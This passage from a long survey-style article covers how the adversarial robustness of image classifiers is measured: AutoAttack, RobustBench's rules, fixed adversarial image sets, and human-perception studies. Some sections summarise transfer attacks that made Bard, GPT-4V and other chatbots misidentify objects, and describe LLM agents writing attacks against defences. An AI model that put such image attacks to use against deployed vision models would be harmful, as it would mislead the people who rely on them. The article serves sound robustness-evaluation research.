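| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Any one of the three gradient attacks would have given nearly the right score for ordinary adversarial training. But the cross-entropy attack barely lowered the accuracy of neural level sets from its clean value of 81.30%, because the large logits made nearly all the gradients vanish. FAB did not fool k-winners-take-all on any image.

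Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks that involve no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the original developers, who had used 180 random restarts. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on six networks that do involve randomness, and every score was lower than the original paper's, in one case 9.9% instead of 47.6%.

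Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks. They and Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences. AutoAttack was only partly successful against two of them, which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely with adaptive attacks.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare networks and excludes defences on which AutoAttack is likely to fail. Croce and colleagues set three conditions. The network must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same answer every time for the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Without the second condition, the meaning of robust accuracy would change, because a network might classify an image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The second condition excludes DiffPure and randomised smoothing, although smoothing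 comes with a robustness guarantee. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

Developers must also publish a paper and normally must share the trained weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, so the leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. One shows accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other shows the lowest figure that any attack has produced, called the best known robust accuracy. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, partly because developers might otherwise fit their defences to AutoAttack.

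The program also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The idea for this warning came from k-winners-take-all, a design in which each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only very close to the image. On a network of this kind, Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues got the 0.16% in the earlier table on a different network, by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step.

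### Where the standard test still errs

Better-fitted attacks have shown that some of the highest scores on RobustBench were too high. MeanSparse is a small addition to an adversarially trained network. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which leaves no slope for an attacker to follow at those points. Another defence adds a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), which moves the network's internal values towards a stable state before it classifies the image. The table compares both defences with the networks they modify, using the best known figure for those networks. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench's separate list for that data set.

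| Addition | Data set | AutoAttack | Best known | Network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, second network | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

The first network with MeanSparse would lead the leaderboard if it were scored with AutoAttack alone. Under Auto-PGD with BPDA, its score was 0.61 points below that of the same network without MeanSparse, a difference of 61 of the 10,000 test images. For the neural ODE, the tester used Auto-PGD to make images against the unmodified network, then tested the neural ODE on those images.

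All these figures are upper bounds, and the modified networks were tested with an extra attack designed for them. A difference of 0.61 points therefore doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but the apparent improvement disappeared in all four cases. RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all, but not for MeanSparse, so a result without a warning may still be unreliable.

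The two columns hardly differ for more conventional networks. The April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists 98 defended networks, and for 94 of them the best known accuracy is within 0.4 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack. The other four are k-winners-take-all, the neural ODE and the two versions with MeanSparse. Researchers may not have designed an attack for each of the 94, but many have tried to find stronger attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues. When Croce and colleagues compared the attacks on it, the best lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points more than the next.

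### Automating the search for an attack

A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to an unusual defence, so some researchers have automated the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, which automatically combines AutoAttack's components. This saves manual work, but AutoAE can only combine methods that people have supplied.

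Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that blocks it. Unlike those tools, language models that write code can read a defence's program and design an attack for it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested this ability in 2025 with a benchmark called AutoAdvExBench. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' own code, though a stronger language model raised the second figure to 21%. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these rates are probably too low for current models.

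### What a sound evaluation reports

A claim of robustness has to be specific enough for someone else to disprove. Athalye and colleagues suggest stating the accuracy, the type and maximum size of the perturbation, and what the attacker knows. They object to limits on the attacker's computing time, because a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the attacks succeed equally often.

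The main result should come from an attack on the complete defence, including any step that cleans or rejects images. Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping this attack as close to plain gradient descent as possible, because it is then easier to diagnose why an attack failed. The developers of one detector had tested it with an attack that combined four goals in a single loss, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated it with a simpler two-stage search. Standard attacks are useful for comparing defences, but a defence may block them only because of weaknesses in those attacks.

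A tester also needs to show that giving the attack more computation would barely change the measured accuracy. For asymmetrical adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten random starts, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. This was one reason they thought their figure of 37% was close to the true value. Testers can also plot accuracy against the perturbation budget to check that it falls steadily and reaches zero when the attack is unlimited.

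A defence's score should be reported alongside scores for the ordinary network and for the same network with adversarial training alone, because several of the thirteen defences re-tested by Tramèr and colleagues were no more robust than one or the other. Releasing the code and trained weights lets others repeat the test. Tramèr and colleagues could re-test all thirteen because every developer had published the code or supplied it on request.

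## Fixed collections of adversarial images

AutoAttack makes new adversarial images for every model it tests, whereas a fixed collection uses the same images for every model. Testing on a fixed collection is quick and works even on commercial models with hidden weights. People also need to check the labels only once, rather than once per model. But accuracy on a fixed collection is not robust accuracy, and its meaning depends on how the images were made or chosen.

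### Why saved images give only an upper bound

Suppose a collection has a saved perturbation δᵢ, within the budget ε, for each photograph xᵢ with label yᵢ. For any classifier f,

min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ] ≤ 1[f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The left side is 1 only if the classifier is right under every permitted perturbation, including the saved one. Averaging over all the photographs gives

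robust accuracy ≤ accuracy on the saved images.

A network's accuracy on a fixed collection of adversarial images equals its worst-case accuracy only if the saved perturbations fool it on every photograph for which some permitted perturbation would. That is unlikely when the attacker made them against a different model. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was much more accurate on images made against other networks than on images made against itself.

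A low score on saved images proves that a model is not robust at the perturbation budget used to make them, but a high score is only weak evidence that it is robust. Rankings based on the collection can also be unfair, because a model whose gradients were used in the attack will usually score worse than an unrelated one, even if both would do equally badly on images made to attack them specifically.

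### Attack-Bard

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, made a set of saved images to fool Bard, then Google's chatbot. They took 100 photographs and used three open image encoders, E₁ to E₃, as substitutes. The attack moves the encodings as far as possible from those of the original photograph, without aiming at any particular wrong answer:

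max_δ Σᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x + δ) − Eᵢ(x)‖₂²,  with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 16/255.

An attack counted as a success only if the chatbot misidentified the main object. Bard misidentified it in 22% of the adversarial images and in none of the unaltered photographs. The same adversarial images misled Bing Chat 26% of the time, GPT-4V 45% and ERNIE Bot 86%. Bing Chat refused to describe another 30%, so it did not necessarily recognise the images that failed to mislead it.

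The Attack-Bard collection that later researchers used has 200 images, which keep the labels of the original photographs. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used these images to study whether longer reasoning makes a model more robust. They tested o1-v, a version of the reasoning model o1 that accepts images, and varied how much it reasoned before answering. The prompt listed the possible classes, and any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker.

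More reasoning generally improved accuracy on both the perturbed images and the originals. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the error rate on the perturbed images fell from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning. In many of the OpenAI group's text tasks, by contrast, attacks almost never succeeded once the model reasoned for long enough.

The 61% accuracy on saved images and the earlier 54% are both upper bounds on robust accuracy. Reasoning raised the bound by 7 points, but o1-v's robust accuracy may not have changed at all. Some of the gain probably came from better classification in general, since accuracy on the original images rose too.

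McDonald and colleagues compared the two gains on five open models. FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA are adversarially trained versions of LLaVA-v1.5, with budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. The other three had no adversarial training. The table gives accuracy with a direct answer and with written reasoning.

| Model | Originals, direct | Originals, reasoning | Perturbed, direct | Perturbed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
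| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The last two models chose from 1,000 classes and the others from 30, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Reasoning helped the three undefended models more on the original images than on the perturbed ones, which widened the gap between the two sets, from 44 to 49.5 points for Qwen. The two defended models improved about equally on both sets. Delta2-LLaVA got one more perturbed image right than originals, which shows that the saved perturbations were weak against that model.

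McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds robustness mainly to models that already have some. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because a single image changes a score by half a point and they counted only gains with a p-value below 0.01. At the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the gains of LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen on perturbed images would also count.

They think this happens because reasoning cannot recover information that the image encoder has lost. They asked the LLaVA models to describe a perturbed photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify the photograph from the descriptions alone. The undefended model described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" when it reasoned briefly and "American coot" when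 it reasoned for longer.

They also ran new white-box attacks on the LLaVA models with a budget of 64/255, using prompts that repeated a true description of the object up to five times. The repetition raised the average number of PGD steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA. However, the extra computation went into reading repeated text, not reasoning. In one example, the attack on Delta2-LLaVA also made a football look like a cube, so people might have changed their answer too.

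Neither study crafted adversarial images against a model while it was reasoning, and Zaremba and colleagues left stronger image attacks to later work. More reasoning did not reliably help commercial models resist the newer transfer attacks described earlier, so there is little reason to expect that reasoning is a sufficient defence.

### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected them as follows:

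1. Choose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that a mistake is serious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.
2. Download photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr have labelled with these classes.
3. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. Delete it if they get any crop right, or if either gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
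4. Keep at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx.
5. Select clear photographs of a single class by hand.

For dragonflies, the group started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452. The group picked 80 of these by hand, though it could have found hundreds more with more time. The whole collection has 7,500 photographs. Graduate students who had memorised the classes checked the labels, and the group estimates their own accuracy at about 90%.

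Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs of these classes right. Their scores on ImageNet-A were far lower:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million photographs | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152, a later convolutional design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

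Much of this drop comes from the selection. If a network gets 90% of photographs right and a tester keeps only the other 10%, the network scores 0% on those, although it is no worse than before. Another network with 90% accuracy would also score 0% if it made the same mistakes, but 90% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first network's. A score on ImageNet-A therefore measures how many of ResNet-50's mistakes a model avoids. Surprisingly, very different networks shared many of those mistakes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored only about 2%.

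Some of the shared mistakes came from backgrounds. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. They classified different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

The scores do not measure how often classifiers fail on ordinary photographs. Only about one dragonfly photograph in nine passed the ResNet-50 filter, and one in a thousand was included in the collection. The comparison with people also favours people, because the filter removed photographs that were easy for the networks, while the manual selection removed those that were unclear to people. People would score worse than ResNet-50 on a collection of photographs that they mislabel but the network classifies correctly.

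Researchers still used ImageNet-A to compare models in 2025. *DINOv3* (2025) tested large image encoders by training a linear classifier on the output of each. PE, which was trained on captioned pictures, scored slightly higher than DINOv3, which was trained without labels. DINOv3 scored higher than SigLIP 2, another caption-trained model, and SigLIP 2 scored higher than ViT-22B, the strongest model trained on labelled photographs. Longer reasoning generally improved o1-v's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Progress on this test is hard to interpret, because a model can score higher by recognising objects better or just by making different mistakes from a ResNet-50.

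### ImageNet-C

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made ImageNet-C by corrupting the standard ImageNet validation photographs. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) lists 15 types of corruption, including blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Each comes in five strengths, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions do not depend on any model's mistakes, so ResNet-50 has no special disadvantage, unlike on ImageNet-A.

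Croce and colleagues explain that the score is the average accuracy over all types and strengths of damage, and that there is no attacker. Suppose a classifier gets 74 of the 75 versions of every photograph right. Its average is 98.7%, but an attacker who could choose the version would reduce its accuracy to 0%. A good score is therefore evidence that a classifier handles these kinds of damage well on average, but it is little evidence of its robust accuracy.

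Accuracy on synthetic corruptions is a weak predictor of accuracy on ImageNet-A. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks greatly improves accuracy on synthetic corruptions, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. In the 2025 comparison, DINOv3 had the best result on ImageNet-C but scored below PE on ImageNet-A.

### Scooter

People can easily see the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) used some of them to catch inattentive participants in a study of whether people notice adversarial changes. The study covered six attacks with no limit on how much a pixel may change. Three recolour parts of the photograph, and the other three use diffusion models to alter or redraw it. Earlier papers had claimed that people do not notice changes of this kind.

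The group started with 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed a single kind of object and that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly. The six attacks produced 6,924 images that this network misclassified. The collection leaves out failed attempts, so the network's accuracy on the altered images is 0%. Because the changes can exceed any pixel budget, another classifier's accuracy on these images does not bound its robust accuracy at 4/255.

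The 346 participants had passed a colour-vision test and practised telling real photographs from modified ones. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), which gave 34,600 ratings. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in 2024, rated the altered images as modified.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the network | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | GPT-4o noticed |
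|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29.5% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61.4% |

No attack met the standard for imperceptibility, which was a difference of at most 0.2 points between the two mean ratings. Failing this test does not by itself prove that people notice the changes, since a small study could fail it by chance. But even for AdvPP, the subtlest attack, the difference was 1.1 points, more than five times the limit.

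Natural Color Fool was the most successful attack on the network and the easiest for people to notice. Yet automatic measures of image quality ranked it best of the six attacks, and their ranking was almost the reverse of the participants'. The network was adversarially trained, so fooling it may have required larger changes than an ordinary network would have. The same attacks might be harder to notice when aimed at a weaker network.

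Participants knew that some images were altered and looked for signs of it, so their ratings measure what an alert viewer can detect. They were never asked to name the object, so a low rating does not show whether they would still give the image its original label. Someone can notice that a lizard has turned an odd colour and still call it a lizard. It is harder to predict whether people would keep the original label for ACA's images, which often only vaguely resemble the original photograph and show its main object in an abstract form.

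## How people respond to images made to fool machines

Researchers who score models on adversarial images assume that people still give each perturbed image its original label. Those who have tested this on volunteers often report that the images "fool" or "influence" people too, but they use these words for any of three results. People may notice that an image has changed, lean towards the attacker's class when they have to choose between two answers, or name the wrong object, and only the last changes the label they give.

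A perturbation can bias people's choices even when they still name the image correctly. Suppose a photograph of a vase has two perturbed versions, and a viewer's visual system gives "vase" 100 units of support in both, but gives "cat" 1.0 unit in one and 1.1 in the other. The viewer calls both pictures a vase. If an experimenter makes the viewer choose which one looks more like a cat, the small difference can affect the choice, and over thousands of answers it will show up as a bias.

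### Noticing the change

Participants in the Scooter study by Fazlija and colleagues easily spotted changes that had no pixel limit. Results for changes with a limit are harder to interpret. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports detection rates of 42% at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255, but these mean little without the rate at which participants also flagged unaltered images. If that rate were 25%, a detection rate of 27.4% would be barely better than guessing. Participants did make more mistakes on the unaltered images at 8/255.

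The same researchers gave ten people 40 images, told them that exactly half were perturbed, and asked for the 20 most suspicious, but all 40 were perturbed at 16/255, ten by each of four attacks. People picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick 20, the rates must average 50% and don't measure how many changes people would notice unprompted. They still show that perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

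People can still recognize an object in an image that has been visibly changed. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered with geometric masks that had fooled several models. They had ten classes to choose from and no time limit, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty. The group was small, however, and the ten classes are easy to tell apart.

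### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) treated people as another black-box target in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made perturbations against an ensemble of ten networks, and put a layer in front of the networks to blur the image away from its centre, as the eye does.

In one experiment, 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by 200 milliseconds of high-contrast random patterns. They then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Perturbations could be as large as 32/255, which is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough to see.

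Any visible disturbance might cause errors in such a short glimpse, so the group also showed people photographs with the perturbation added upside down. A flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the object. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

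Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their first experiment has the same design as the 2018 one and the same number of participants in each group, and the two papers share several authors, so it is probably a new analysis of the 2018 data rather than an independent repetition.

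In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, participants had to choose between cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog" at 40/255. Participants picked the attacker's class more than half the time in all three groups. This is better evidence of a bias than extra errors are, because damage to the image could explain extra errors but not a preference for one particular wrong answer. The preference was statistically significant only when people answered quickly.

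Most of the misnaming disappears when people have more time. Elsayed and colleagues report that their perturbations generally do not change people's answers when they can look for as long as they like. In a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, 50 people misnamed 13.5% of the animals with unflipped perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that part of such a gap may arise because the unflipped perturbations cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

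The short glimpse was supposed to limit people to a first pass through the visual system, which resembles the one-way computation of an ordinary network. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* tested a related idea with corrupted photographs instead of adversarial ones. Participants saw each image for 8.3 to 267 milliseconds and had to answer within 800 milliseconds. According to the paper's title, people and machines differ early in processing, which counts against the idea that hurrying people is enough to make them err like a network.

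### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a neural network had mislabelled images. They described the network to participants as a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. Many of the images did not depict an object, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Other images were handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with an adversarial texture.

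In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label and a random label from the same set, and 98% of them chose the machine's label more often than chance. When the alternative was the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for one blob-like image, 91% still did so. In one version, people answered the question "What is this?" by picking one of 48 labels, without having to think about a machine, and 90% of them matched the network more often than chance.

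Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses blindly matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would be counted as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people gave the network's answer. The table shows both measures.

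| Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Generated patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Generated patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Generated patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
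| Television-like static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits, without the original | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on even half the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. For example, one that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

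The alternative labels mattered just as much. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the generated patterns and offered four labels for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared some visible feature with the image. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers picked these lookalike labels by eye for their plausibility, so neither figure is a natural rate of agreement. A glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano could equally be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. People could narrow the image down to a group of objects like these, but the network chose "volcano" with over 99% confidence from 1,000 labels that included the other three.

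They also made new static-like images with a gradient attack on AlexNet and ResNet-18. People had to pick which of three images contained a given object, and they did no better than chance on any of them. People did not share the networks' label even for patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. When competing labels were offered, a randomly chosen person and a randomly chosen network agreed only about 10% of the time. These results limit the idea behind the 2018 experiment, that attacks which transfer well between machines will also transfer to people. They do not contradict the small effect that Elsayed and colleagues found, because the patterns were not photographs.

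Zhou and Firestone's eight experiments all concern a bias in how people choose among the answers offered. The researchers did not claim that people mistake the images for objects. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but they suggested that a network cannot express this difference because it must always pick a label. They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda photograph. The experiment with digits gives no evidence that people misread the original digit, because participants could not choose it.

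### Two-level perturbations and unlimited time

These experiments leave open whether perturbations of the usual size affect people at all. Veerabadran and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 and let people look until they had decided. On each trial, two perturbed versions of the same photograph appeared side by side. Both showed the same object, so recognising it did not help. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

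- **More or less like the true class.** One version of a cat photograph made networks more confident in "cat", and the other made them less confident. People chose the more cat-like picture. A perturbation that merely sharpened or blurred the cat could also produce this result.
- **A mirrored control.** One version pushed networks towards a wrong class, and the other carried the same perturbation reversed left to right. The two perturbations match in strength, but people might simply choose the picture that looks more distorted.
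- **Two wrong classes.** One version of a photograph pushed networks towards "cat", say, and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one.

The test with two wrong classes has the best control, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question. A general preference for the sharper or the more distorted picture cannot explain that. The test's weakness is that the question makes little sense when neither picture looks anything like a cat.

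In all three experiments, people chose the networks' predicted picture more often than chance. The bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in the experiment with the true class and 5 to 7 points in the other two, and it grew with the perturbation budget. At a budget of 2/255, people made the predicted choice between two wrong classes 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used.

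A bias of 2 points is too small to see in any one person's answers. Someone who answered 100 such questions would make 52 predicted choices on average, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 5 in either direction. In Google DeepMind's account of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. In a separate test, people made few errors naming single images, even at 16/255.

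In direct comparisons, people judged perturbations from a transformer to be more like the intended class than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, many of them along outlines already in the photograph. This suggests that people respond to faint changes in shape, although the correlation between edges and individual choices was weak (0.16).

At the usual perturbation budgets, these results mostly support the assumption behind the scoring. The perturbations slightly shift people's answers in a forced choice but don't change what they call the object. However, a perturbation made against a different kind of network can affect people much more.

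### Perturbations that change the name

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) generated perturbed images by running PGD on four ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Their 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, before clicking one of nine animal categories.

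With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations made against the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When the perturbations were made against the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. This figure alone does not prove that people saw a different animal, because someone who recognized nothing in the image and clicked at random among nine buttons would miss the original 89% of the time.

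In the targeted version of the experiment, the researchers perturbed each image towards a particular animal, and people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. Haste did not explain the misnaming, since untargeted perturbations gave much the same result at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. When the researchers started with photographs from the internet, people chose the intended animal 55% of the time.

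Whether a budget of 30 is small depends on the comparison. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people still recognise objects under random noise with a length of up to 30. But in a 224 × 224 photograph, changing every value by about 20 steps out of 255 produces a perturbation of this length. The next table puts the budgets on one scale, assuming that resolution and that every value changes by the full budget.

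| Experiment or test | Budget | Largest L2 length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, two wrong classes | 2/255 | 3 | 52% made the predicted choice, chance 50% |
| Usual ImageNet test | 4/255 | 6 | – |
| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted | L2, 30 | 30 | 60% named the target, chance 11% |
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief glimpse | 32/255 | 49 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |

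The perturbations that changed most people's answers were smaller than those that raised the error rate by a few points in 2018, so size alone does not determine the effect. They were still about five times as large as the usual ImageNet budget allows. Gaziv and colleagues also report that perturbations made using networks trained with an L-infinity budget, the kind most common on leaderboards, had much weaker effects on people.

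People may also misname images when the perturbations are smaller. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an image of a house, perturbed by at most 8/255, that most observers and the attacked model classified as a road. It presents such cases as examples, without the controls used in the experiments above.

If most people call a perturbed image of a frog a bird, it is not obvious that they are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues could identify mistakes in their own experiment by comparing hurried viewers with viewers who had unlimited time. They acknowledge that an experiment without a time limit would need a better source of truth than human labels. A benchmark designed to follow human judgement cannot count "bird" as wrong, even though an attacker who knows that the original photograph showed a frog still could.

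### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a network's failure on an image people find easy does not by itself show a deep difference between them. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats, so their clumsy hands hide what they know. A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one sign language instead, and it still failed to learn the grammar.

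Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Experimenters can give the machine human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their blurring layer. They can give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. They can also adapt the task to each. For example, people recognise small crops of a photograph almost perfectly down to a certain size and then suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually when tested on crops chosen to suit people, but they also failed suddenly when the crops were chosen to suit networks. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also warn that using people as the reference point can distort how results are interpreted. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* repeats Firestone's distinction in its advice on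 testing current AI.

The different limits on people and machines cannot fully explain why they respond differently to perturbed images. Dujmović and colleagues argue that many attacks change colour, pose or other things that people see perfectly well and ignore, which counts against the suggestion that people resist tiny perturbations only because their eyes cannot resolve them. The fixed list of labels also explains less than it did in 2019, because the commercial models that described a perturbed panda as a dog could have used any words.

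The distinction between competence and performance matters most for theories of vision. Someone who relies on a classifier to read road signs needs to know how it performs, because its wrong answers are just as dangerous even if it has an underlying competence that they don't reveal.

### No gradient through a person

Firestone's advice to adapt the task to each system is hard to follow here. A test that matched the attacks on networks would search for images that exploit a person's weaknesses, but nobody can compute a gradient through a person to guide that search.

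Attacks that rely only on a target's answers are impractical to run on people because they need too many answers. Square Attack may use 5,000 queries on a single image. At one answer every two seconds, a volunteer would need almost three hours for that image, and would remember what it originally showed long before the end. By comparison, participants in Gaziv and colleagues' study judged 130 images in a whole session.

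All the experiments with perturbed photographs are transfer attacks, in which researchers design perturbations against networks as substitutes for the brain and then show them to people. People's accuracy under these attacks is only an upper bound on their accuracy under the worst perturbation, just as a network's accuracy on a fixed test set is only an upper bound on its own. Their robustness to attacks aimed directly at them is unknown. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible explanations for why people recover when they have time to look: feedback connections in the brain may make them more robust, or people may be just as vulnerable to perturbations that researchers cannot find using feedforward networks. The experiments so far cannot distinguish between these explanations.

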